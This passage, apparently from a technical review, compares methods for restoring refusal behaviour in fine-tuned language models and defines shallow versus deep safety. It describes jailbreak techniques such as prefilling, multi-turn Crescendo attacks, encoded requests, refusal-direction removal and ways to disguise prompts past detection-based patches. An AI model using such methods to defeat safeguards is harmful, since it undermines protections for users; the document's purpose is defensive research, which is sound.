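False alarms can be just as damaging. When a competing team tested CAST, all three of their models scored 0% on two mathematics tests. The team traced the failure in Llama-3.1-8B to the detector, which placed most of the mathematics problems on the harmful side of its threshold. CAST's developers warn that it is highly sensitive to its settings, which the competing team had chosen for these tests. CAST may not always ruin performance on mathematics, but these results show that a threshold can fail badly on prompts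 unlike those used to set it.

Bosco and Srinivasan compared detector-triggered steering with a simple rule that returns a stock refusal whenever the same detector flags a prompt. Steering only matched the rule, so in their experiments the detector supplied all of the protection and the refusal vector added none. The stock refusal also takes less compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything.

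### How AlphaSteer leaves harmless prompts alone

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It computes the steering vector from the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔh,

where Δ is a matrix that should turn harmful activations into the refusal vector and harmless ones into zero. Sheng and colleagues collected activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. They then required that

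ΔH_b = 0.

To satisfy this, they look for directions in which harmless activations have no component, which together form the null space. Let P be the matrix that keeps the part of an activation lying in the null space and removes the rest. P removes harmless activations entirely, so PH_b = 0. If Δ = MP for some matrix M, then ΔH_b = MPH_b = 0, and harmless prompts stay unaffected however large λ is.

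M can then be fitted to produce refusals. Sheng and colleagues did this with 2,000 harmful prompts, choosing M so that Δ maps the prompts' activations as closely as possible to r. This regression has an exact formula for its solution, so it needs no gradient training. Fitting M took 90 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, while training the model to refuse on the same amount of data took 20 minutes and gave worse results.

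The constraint holds only approximately, because harmless activations use almost every direction a little. The team therefore treats the least-used directions, typically 60% of the total, as unused. The constraint also doesn't protect a new harmless prompt that looks nothing like the sample. The team tested this by leaving all mathematics out of the harmless data. Llama's score on school mathematics stayed at 84%, and Qwen's fell from 95% to 91%, so other kinds of text seem to cover most of the directions that mathematics uses.

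Each cell in the table below gives the share of jailbreak prompts refused, the share of harmless questions that sound alarming but were answered, and the score on school mathematics.

| Steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% / 92% / 81% | 21% / 97% / 96% | 25% / 82% / 79% |
| CAST | 81% / 90% / 0% | 67% / 94% / 0% | 73% / 76% / 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% / 91% / 84% | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98% / 79% / 79% |

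These results are strong for a static test, and none of the seven attack methods appeared in AlphaSteer's training data. The weakest result was on requests written in code, of which Llama refused 63%.

A small change in steering strength can greatly change the refusal rate. Against one attack that scrambles the text of a request, Llama refused 0% of requests at λ = 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5. The toy model predicts this kind of jump, because steering has no effect until it moves the prompt's activations past the refusal threshold. A developer who chose the strength using easier attacks could set it slightly too low for this one.

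For a model with 4,096 activations per token, AlphaSteer's multiplication by Δ takes about 17 million multiplications at each steered layer, while adding a fixed vector takes only a few thousand additions. The extra arithmetic is still small compared with the roughly 200 million multiplications such a layer already performs.

### Amplifying a refusal feature

A sparse autoencoder can find features to steer without labelled sets of prompts. It is a separate network trained to convert a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the activations from that list. Each number is called a feature, and some features correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours. To steer the model, researchers fix one feature at a high value and pass the rebuilt activations to the next layer.

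In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training, refuse more often by amplifying a sparse autoencoder feature. Of the autoencoder's 24,576 features, fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens of a single refusal, and they tried amplifying these on 250 other prompts. One feature raised refusals most consistently. Fixing its activation at 10 raised the refusal rate on a set of unsafe prompts, some of them jailbreaks, from 58% to 91%, and fixing it at 12 raised the rate to 96%.

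They also ran a multi-turn test, which is rare in this literature. They used Crescendo, an attack that works towards a harmful request over several turns, on five harmful topics. The table compares steering with simply instructing the model to consider safety before it answers.

| Phi-3 Mini | Crescendo success rate | Safe prompts refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
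| Unchanged | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering carries over to conversations, although the feature came from one reply to one request. But the written instruction stopped more attacks on average, with far smaller side effects. With the feature set to 12, the model refused more than two thirds of the safe prompts and lost about half of its general knowledge score. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the knowledge and mathematics tests, so refusals can't explain the losses there. The feature apparently has other functions in the model besides refusal, and holding it at a high value on every token disrupts them.

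### Correcting each token at a learned boundary

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method that engineers use to keep robots out of unsafe positions. Its system, BarrierSteer, monitors the hidden state h, the list of activations for one token at one layer. Small neural networks learn a score b(h) that is positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. They are trained on answers that a classifier has labelled safe or unsafe. Each token takes the label of its whole answer, which yields about 2.75 million examples per model.

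If the score for the current token is positive, BarrierSteer does nothing. If it is negative, the step to the corrected hidden state must satisfy

∇b(h_t) · u + αb(h_t) ≥ 0.

Here h_t is the current token's hidden state, u is the step from the previous token's hidden state to the corrected one, and ∇b is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The first term estimates how much the step changes the score. If the score is −3 and α is 0.1, the step must raise it by at least 0.3. Of the steps that satisfy the condition, BarrierSteer takes the one closest to the step the model would have taken without correction. The size and direction of the correction therefore depend on the current hidden state and the step that led to it.

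Tran and colleagues prove that such steps reduce the violation if their simple description of the local movement is accurate. They acknowledge that one correction may not move a hidden state to the safe side, and that a state on the safe side can still lead to harmful text.

The table gives average results before and after the patch. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but alarming questions that the model refuses.

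| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

BarrierSteer's near-zero attack success rates show that it generalises to new harmful requests. They don't show whether it generalises to new attack methods, because all nine methods in the test had also supplied training data. AlphaSteer faced a harder test in this respect.

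Whether the side effects stay small also depends on α. Tran and colleagues give α = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for every model except Qwen2 match the ones they list for 0.1. On Ministral, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 increased over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cut the mathematics score from 63% to 10%.

Corrections are fast, taking 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 for SaP, an earlier method that searches for each correction step by step. Steering increased the time Qwen2-1.5B took to generate a full set of answers from 35.3 to 39.4 seconds.

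To test whether the detector alone explained the gains, Tran and colleagues used it to trigger fixed interventions on Gemma-2-9B. Adding a fixed vector cut ASR only from 19.5% to 18.2%, and removing a fixed direction cut it to 12.5%, while BarrierSteer cut it to zero. They credit the difference to corrections that adapt to the hidden state. But their fixed vector was weak, lowering ASR only to 19.0% even when they added it to every prompt at the one strength they used. Sheng and colleagues' fixed vector made the same model refuse 99% of a different set of jailbreaks. The comparison therefore shows that weak fixed steering fails, but not that all fixed steering does. It also omits a stock refusal, which did as well as steering in Bosco and Srinivasan's work.

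### Does a changing correction escape the constant margin?

A fixed vector adds 4 to the toy prompt's score however far an attacker has lowered it, whereas BarrierSteer can make a larger correction when the score falls further. Suppose its boundary lies exactly at the refusal threshold, so that b is the score minus 2, and let α be 0.1. If the previous token scored 1 and the current one drops to −1, b is −3 and the step from the previous token's score must be at least +0.3, which gives a corrected score of 1.3. If the attacker lowers the current token's score to −3 instead, b is −5 and the corrected score is 1.5. The correction grows from 2.3 to 4.5, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the score further.

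Neither corrected score reaches 2, however, so the model still wouldn't refuse on this token. The correction is also much smaller if the previous token's score was already −1, because the step of 0.3 then raises the score only to −0.7. The size of this kind of correction has no fixed maximum or guaranteed minimum.

AlphaSteer's push is proportional to whatever Δ picks up outside the directions that harmless prompts use, so an attacker can weaken the push by disguising a harmful prompt. Suppose a typical harmful prompt gets the full push of 4. If the disguise halves the signal that Δ picks up, the push is 2 and the score ends at 1, so the attack succeeds without lowering the original score. Coded requests may be a real example, since Llama refused all of them with the fixed vector but only 63% with AlphaSteer.

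State-dependent steering thus replaces a known margin with one that depends on how well the patch detects harm from the activations. If detection is reliable, the patch can resist inputs that would overwhelm a fixed vector, but an attacker who evades detection can weaken the correction or prevent it entirely. Static tests can't show whether attackers can do this, because their prompts weren't written to evade the patch, but both teams also ran adaptive attacks.

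### HyperSafe guards the model without repairing it

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) started from models weakened by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 22 ordinary datasets, then attached a small side network to each resulting model. The side network reads the fine-tuned model's activations and scores every prompt for harm. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest exactly as before.

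Training a side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so a separate network, trained once per model family, generates them. It takes a fine-tuned model's average activations on 50 ordinary prompts and outputs the weights of a side network for that model. The side network is about 3% to 4% of the size of the model it monitors.

Aliev and colleagues tested this on 12 models from each family, all fine-tuned on data that was not used in the training. Fine-tuning had raised the average rate of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the family and the set of prompts. HyperSafe cut each average to 0.1% or less, below the 0.2% to 4.7% of the original aligned models. Average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen, although one Llama model's accuracy at classifying news fell by 3.5 points. The harmful prompts were all plain requests.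 The team measured the effect on harmless prompts by task accuracy, which gives little evidence of how the patched models handle harmless questions that sound dangerous.

HyperSafe screens prompts with a side network and leaves the fine-tuned model's weights and activations unchanged, so the weakened model has no other protection against harmful prompts that the side network misses. The near-zero rates measure how well a classifier recognises harmful prompts, so they can't show that the model itself has regained any safety. AlphaSteer and BarrierSteer do change the computation that produces the answer, but they too work only while the extra code is running. CAST is more like HyperSafe than its use of a refusal vector suggests, because its protection also depends on a single decision about the prompt.

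## What "shallow" and "deep" safety can mean

Researchers call a model's safety shallow when it holds for ordinary requests but fails under pressure, though they differ on which kind of pressure they mean. An attacker may control the start of the answer, the wording of the request, or the weights, and a model that resists one of these attacks may fail against another. Some researchers instead examine the model's internals to check whether it still detects harmful requests.

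### Four kinds of depth

| Kind of depth | What the tester does | Safety is shallow if |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Writes the first words of the answer (prefilling) | The model carries on with a harmful answer that it would not have started |
| Prompt depth | Searches for prompts, using the model's replies or internal numbers as feedback (adaptive attack) | A modest search finds prompts that get harmful answers |
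| Weight depth | Fine-tunes the model, perturbs its weights or removes a refusal direction | A small change brings harmful answers back |
| Representation depth | Trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations | The activations no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones |

Token depth has the most exact definition. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is

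P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. Safety training can bring the product to zero through the first factor alone. In the extreme case described by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the first factor is 0 and the second is still 1. The model then never starts a harmful answer but always finishes one that somebody else has started. Deep safety means that the rest of the answer stays improbable after any number k of harmful tokens. To test this, a tester supplies the first k tokens and records how ASR changes as k grows.

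Two other measures go by similar names. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety depth" for the position in the answer at which the model refuses, and assumes that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun one. Other researchers measure how far safety training moved the model's next-token probabilities at each position (the KL divergence). This shows where training changed the model, but a large change late in the answer doesn't prove that the model would stop there.

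Prompt depth only makes sense relative to an attacker's budget, since an attacker with more attempts will usually find more prompts that work. For example, in *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 20% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 fixed harmful prompts. They then ran the same automated search against both models on 50 of those prompts. Qwen's ASR on this subset rose from 24% to 48%, while Llama's rose only from 20% to 22%, a difference that could not have been predicted from the static test.

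The tests of weight depth differ in strength. Fine-tuning on harmful examples pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Storing the weights at lower precision or adding random noise to them is untargeted, but *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists both among the changes that can weaken safety. Removing a direction is quick and precise. When Ma and colleagues removed the strongest refusal direction from Qwen's weights, static ASR rose from 20% to 64%, while its mathematics and general knowledge scores each fell by one point. But *Fool's Gold* (2026) points out that refusals in newer models involve several directions, so removing only one is an easy test for them to pass.

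Representation depth depends on a distinction that *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) draws between recognising that a request is harmful and refusing it. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at a late layer of the model but still led to a harmful answer. A good probe score therefore shows that information about harmfulness is present, but the rest of the model may not use it. *HARC* (2026) compared several attacks and found that one suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while another, which disguises requests as code, suppressed both.

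### Deep in one way, shallow in another

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) prefilled Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers with a short agreeable opening, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. A probe reading the end of the prompt gave the requests that the model now answered an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. The model's safety was shallow in that a short opening removed most refusals, but deep in that its activations clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The prefill couldn't have changed the probe's reading, because later tokens can't alter activations already computed for earlier ones. Kwon found that this separation was strong to begin with and that the model complied anyway.

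Qi and colleagues produced a different mixture of depths by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. With 40 tokens prefilled, ASR fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Fine-tuning the improved model on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR to 55.2%, which is lower than the ordinary chat model's 88.9% after the same attack but still far from safe. Against prompts found by search, ASR fell only partway, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Training for token depth therefore also added some prompt depth and weight depth, but much less of either.

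Safety can also be deep against fine-tuning but shallow against information supplied in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to survive more than a few dozen. But the models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Their protection came from missing knowledge rather than a tendency to refuse, and no patch to an already trained model is likely to reproduce it.

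### The recovered share

A patched model that does badly on one of these tests may have a weak patch, or its aligned original may have been just as weak. The recovered share distinguishes the two:

recovered share = (ASR weakened − ASR patched) / (ASR weakened − ASR original).

A share of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 (or 100%) means it brought ASR back to the original model's level. The share exceeds 1 if the patched model is safer than the original on that test, and it is negative if the patch made the model less safe. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same ratio as "performance gap recovered", to measure how much of a strong model's ability survives training on a weaker model's labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes it in terms of errors, which gives the form above.

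The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Original ASR | Weakened ASR | Patched ASR | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak patch | 10% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Weak original | 38% | 50% | 40% | 83% |
| Little damage | 10% | 12% | 11% | 50% |
| Overwhelming attack | 96% | 99% | 97% | 67% |

The top two models are equally unsafe after patching. The patch restored only 10 of the 40 points that the first model lost in fine-tuning. It restored 10 of the 12 that the second lost, and most of that model's remaining weakness was there before fine-tuning. A developer would look for a better patch for the first model and a safer original model for the second.

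When a model has lost little safety, a small measurement error can change the share a lot. For the model with little damage, measuring the original's ASR as 11% instead of 10% would have changed the share from 50% to 100%. The same error in the weak-patch case would have changed it from 25% to 26%. Errors of this size are routine with a few hundred prompts. When the data can't rule out that the model lost no safety, the confidence interval for the share is unbounded, and it is better to report only the three rates.

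A very strong attack also shrinks the denominator of the recovered share, because it breaks the original model almost as often as the weakened one. A patched model can then have a recovered share of 67% and still answer 97% of harmful requests.

Each share applies to only one test. If a patch scores 95% on plain requests and 10% under prefilling, with a large denominator in both cases, it has restored the refusals but not the original model's token depth.

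Equal averages can also hide differences on individual prompts. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about repairs that try to undo the effect of memorised test questions on a model's scores. If a repair overcorrects on half the questions and undercorrects on the rest, the average can match the clean model's exactly even though no single question's score does. Similarly, an original and a patched model could each answer 10 of 100 harmful requests, but a different 10. The recovered share would be 100%, although the patched model answers ten requests that the original refused. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, with several answers to each, would reveal this.

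### Must a patch be shallow?

There is a simple argument that no patch can make a model's safety deeper than ordinary alignment does:

1. Patches restore refusals to plain harmful requests.
2. In aligned models, those refusals rest on the first few tokens of the answer.
3. Patches reuse the same mechanism.

It would follow that a patched model's safety is at most as deep as that of an ordinarily aligned one.

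Static tests mostly support premise 1, with exceptions such as the medical model that RESTA made less safe. But the conclusion also requires that patches restore *only* the refusals described in premise 1, and static tests can't establish that. Ma and colleagues found that developers of safety-aware merging methods other than EnchTable had relied on static tests, so whether those methods restore deeper safety is untested. There is some reason to suspect that they don't. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), a repair that used further training brought refusals of plain requests close to the original level, but prefilling still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

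For premise 2, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the opening tokens. They attribute this partly to the example refusals used in training, which people write with the refusal at the start and hardly ever after the answer has begun to help. They add that in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training has little to correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. If a model already tends to continue an answer as it began, the training signal late in the answer is weak, and the probabilities there stay close to those of the pretrained model.

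But this holds for particular models and kinds of training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the depth of safety more broadly as an open measurement question. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and on safety prompts their next-token probabilities stay far from the base model's well beyond the opening of the reply. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) writes an assessment before its decision, and the effect of training spreads across that assessment but fades after the decision. Overwriting the decision changes how safe the reply is, so in that model the vulnerable point may have moved later.

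Premise 3 is plausible because most patches copy a safety vector, a set of weights to merge or a refusal direction from an aligned model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after the later stages of training and concluded that this training mainly strengthens the step from recognising harm to refusing. A patch copied from such a model may therefore transfer little beyond that strengthened step.

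A patch can still use the mechanism at places in the answer where ordinary alignment does not. BarrierSteer, for example, checks every token. Kwon added a harm direction to the activations throughout a prefilled answer, and the model refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with at most 7% without the addition and 14% with random directions of the same size. Partway through an answer, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which gives the model another chance to refuse. This method depends entirely on the model's existing safety training but can stop a harmful answer at any point. The conclusion could therefore be false even if premise 3 is true. Merging in a safe model that had learned to recover from harmful openings might also add depth that the original model never had.

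Even if all three premises held, the argument would cover only token depth, not prompts found by search or further fine-tuning. It also sets only an upper limit on depth, so a patch could be much shallower than ordinary alignment. Finding out how deep real patches go requires testing them with prefilling, adaptive attacks and changes to the weights.

### Hard cases

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so it would pass every test that only measures harmful answers and have a recovered share of at least 100%. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came close to this when they rewrote requests in look-alike characters, inside a template that mentioned the encoding. It refused 99% of both the harmful requests and harmless requests on the same themes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of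 the harmless ones, so a test with only harmful requests would rank Llama first.

Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. In plain text the gap was just over 80 points for both Llama and Qwen, but under the encoding it fell to zero for Llama and 61 points for Qwen. A fair test of depth needs harmless requests tested under the same conditions as the harmful ones, such as the same kind of search or the same change to the weights, because otherwise a patch that has made a model useless can appear to have made it safe.

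A patch that restores the original weights exactly has a recovered share of 100% on every test where the share is defined, and it matches the original model in all four kinds of depth. But it also removes whatever the model learned from fine-tuning, so the share means little without a task score. A share of 100% also doesn't imply deep safety. If prefilling succeeded against the original model half the time, it will succeed against the restored model half the time too.

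A forced refusal prefix makes every answer begin with an apology, which can sharply lower the attack success rate (ASR) even in a model with no safety training. But an attacker who controls the start of the answer can replace the apology, and someone running the weights can leave it out. The prefix itself therefore has almost no depth, though the model may still recognize harm. It would also make the model turn away harmless users.

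A separate classifier that checks each prompt, much as HyperSafe does, is harder to classify as shallow or deep. Prefilling can't affect it, because it checks the prompt before the answer begins, but rewording the prompt might. Kwon's probe gave harmful prompts an average score of 0.97 when their phrasing resembled its training data, but only 0.49 on a set of unsafe prompts phrased differently. The whole system can also be deep in tokens even if the model behind the classifier would continue any harmful answer, so a tester has to specify whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its classifier. For a company that runs its own service, the result for the whole system matters most. An open-weight model has to pass the test alone, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the classifier.

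## Does safety last beyond the first words of an answer?

In ordinarily aligned models, safety weakens sharply after the opening words. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.4% of plain harmful requests, but to 47.4% when testers wrote the first four tokens of each answer (prefilling). Fine-tuning raised both rates. The training-free patch Safe LoRA and a gradient-based repair each restored a smaller share of the lost safety under prefilling than on plain requests.

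### How far into an answer safety training reaches

In 2024 Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B at each position in an answer. Their material was 330 harmful instructions, with harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At position k they compared the aligned model's probabilities for the next token with the pretrained model's, using the KL divergence:

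KL_k = Σ_v P_aligned(v | x, y_<k) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / P_pretrained(v | x, y_<k)].

Here x is the request, y_<k is the answer before position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. At the first token, the pretrained model refuses with probability 0.10 and the aligned model with probability 0.98, which gives a divergence of 2.16. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, and the divergence is 0.04. Safety training has made refusal at that point five times as likely, but the aligned model still continues the harmful answer 95% of the time.

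Both real models followed this pattern, with much larger divergences over the first few tokens than over later ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* later measured the divergence on Llama-3.1-8B at about 1.8 early in the answer and 0.5 further on.

Such a local change can look like thorough safety because a model that begins a refusal tends to finish it. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. When Qi and colleagues started the pretrained Llama-2-7B's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Text that starts with a refusal and then complies is rare, so pretraining is enough to teach a model to continue a refusal once it has started.

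Attackers and defenders can both exploit this consistency. When the team prefilled more tokens of the harmful answers, the aligned models' ASR climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%. In *ShallowDefend*, where the model writes down a decision before its reply, forcing that decision to be a refusal produced a safe reply in every case, even before the model had any of the method's training.

Harmful fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities most at the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi and colleagues found when they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Refusals that depend on a few tokens are quick to remove, and may be quick to restore for the same reason.

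### Longer prefills and newer models

*Any-Depth Alignment* extended the prefilling test from dozens of tokens to thousands. Well-aligned models rarely produce long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it answered every harmful question in four benchmarks. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave other models the first part of each answer and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase, so a model that apologised and then continued the harmful answer counted as refusing.

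On one benchmark, 25 prefilled tokens cut the refusal rate of open-weight chat models from nearly 100% to below 10%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss did no better than the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing with more prefilled tokens, but after 100 it refused less than 25% of the time. Both gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Recovery training, in which a model practises breaking off a harmful answer, made safety fail later in the answer. With 500 tokens prefilled, a version of Gemma-2-9B with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of requests across the four benchmarks, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3% on any of them. The low attack success rate that Qi and colleagues reached with such training at 40 prefilled tokens is therefore weak evidence of safety against a prefill ten times as long.

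Even short prefills differ a lot in strength. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, a four-token prefill succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 47.5% of the time, and a complete prepared opening succeeded 90.1% of the time. The complete opening worked on 85.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 96.1% of requests to the newer Qwen3-8B, but on only 23.0% of requests to the much older Llama-2-7B-Chat. Token depth has evidently not grown steadily with each model generation. Because prefills vary in strength, comparing a patched model with its aligned original is valid only if both are tested with the same prefill.

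### Why the later tokens get less training

Besides the shortage of mid-answer refusals in training data that Qi and colleagues blame, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes a cause within the training procedure. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with one term for each token t of the answer,

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t),

and each term pulls on the weights with a strength given by its gradient. The team argues that early tokens pull hardest, for two reasons. The prediction of an early token depends on a shorter stretch of text, so less of the signal is lost on its way back through the network. Every later prediction also depends on the early tokens, so the weights that shape the opening receive a pull from many terms at once. Training then ends with the later positions only partly changed.

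The team mainly counted base-favoured tokens, which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

This count is weak support for the theory. Probabilities sum to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and even a perfectly trained model would have some tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability. The count also falls later in the answer, which, taken at face value, would mean that training is least complete at the opening. The comparison is also between a pretrained Llama-3.1 and the chat version of Llama-3, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with safety training.

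A decoding experiment is more informative. The team ran the pretrained model alongside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, at every step, lowered the score of each base-favoured token v:

new score(v) = aligned(v) − α × (pretrained(v) − aligned(v)).

The model converts the scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If a token scores 2 in the aligned model and 3 in the pretrained one, an α of 2 lowers its score to 0. With this penalty, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The formula can only magnify differences that already exist between the two models. The aligned model must therefore still score harmful text lower than the pretrained model does late in an answer, though the difference is too small to make it stop.

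This method, called contrastive decoding, needs no training, so it could serve as a patch, but it requires running a second model alongside the first the whole time. Most benchmark scores moved by about a point, but one on recognising toxic text fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. None of the benchmarks measures how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the team applied the method to the original aligned model, not to one weakened by fine-tuning.

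To avoid running two models, the team also built the penalty into a training method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this method cut the success rate of prefilling from 23.0% to 0.5%. Recovery training, which adds a few hundred examples of the missing kind, cut it to 0.8%. Those examples would be unlikely to work so well if weak gradients late in the answer were the main obstacle, so the lack of suitable examples probably explains more of the problem, at least in that model.

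### What repairs recover after fine-tuning

The models tested so far had kept their original safety training. Bach and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Dolly's 15,000 everyday instructions, then tried to restore their safety.

Their method is based on comparing a model's loss before and after fine-tuning. Loss measures how improbable a text is under the model. Across six models, the losses before and after had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.995 on harmful prompts, but never above 0.55 and sometimes close to zero on everyday instructions. They conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety into a less influential part of the weights and does not erase it. However, the correlations show only that harmful texts keep much the same order of improbability after fine-tuning, not that the model would refuse to write them.

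The repair raises the loss on harmful examples while allowing the loss on the fine-tuning data to rise by only a small amount. Each step changes the weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm.

The gradient ∇L_harm points in the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest. The Hessian matrix H measures the curvature of the fine-tuning task's loss in each direction, and multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H shortens the step where that curvature is high. Suppose two weights affect the harmful loss equally, but the task loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. Before any rescaling, the repair moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10, so nearly all the change is in the weight to which the task loss is less sensitive.

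A real model has far too many weights for anyone to compute H. Bach and colleagues therefore repair only the LoRA add-on and estimate the inverse of H from about ten small trial steps and the resulting changes in gradient. In practice they mix some harmful examples into this estimate. They repeat the procedure three times, and each round takes about seven and a half minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama on one high-end graphics processor.

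This repair is not training-free, because it uses gradients to change the deployed model's weights. Bach and colleagues compare it with other methods including Safe LoRA, which is training-free and uses only matrix arithmetic to move selected layers most of the way back to the aligned original. Their text doesn't give Safe LoRA's exact prefilling result, but *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, from the same group, does. The table combines the two papers' results for Llama-3.1-8B. Both papers use the same fine-tuning recipe and report the same figures for the original model. The last row shows the training method that suppresses base-favoured tokens.

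| Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, plain requests | Recovered share | ASR, four tokens prefilled | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned original | 1.4% | | 47.4% | |
| After fine-tuning | 25.5% | | 78.4% | |
| Safe LoRA (training-free) | 11.0% | 60% | 73.4% | 16% |
| Curvature-aware repair (uses gradients) | 3.0% | 93% | 63.0% | 50% |
| Suppressing base-favoured tokens (uses gradients) | 1.0% | 102% | 44.5% | 109% |

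For the curvature-aware repair, the shares are

plain requests: (25.5 − 3.0) / (25.5 − 1.4) = 93%

prefilling: (78.4 − 63.0) / (78.4 − 47.4) = 50%.

The repair is only half complete under prefilling, although the static test alone would suggest that it was almost complete. When prefilled, the repaired model still gives a harmful answer to nearly two thirds of the requests. Most of those failures would have occurred in the aligned original too, since it gave harmful answers to 47.4% of the requests. Bach and colleagues describe their result as approaching the original's robustness, but that is a generous description because the repaired model's rate is halfway between those of the original and the damaged model.

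The difference between 93% and 50% is hard to explain by chance. If the 382 test prompts are a random sample of harmful requests, the true shares are probably between about 85% and 102% for the first figure and between 31% and 68% for the second. For Safe LoRA under prefilling, the range is from slightly below zero to about 34%, so the patch may have restored nothing. These ranges account only for the choice of prompts. The prefilling figures come from a single model, and another fine-tuning run might give different ones.

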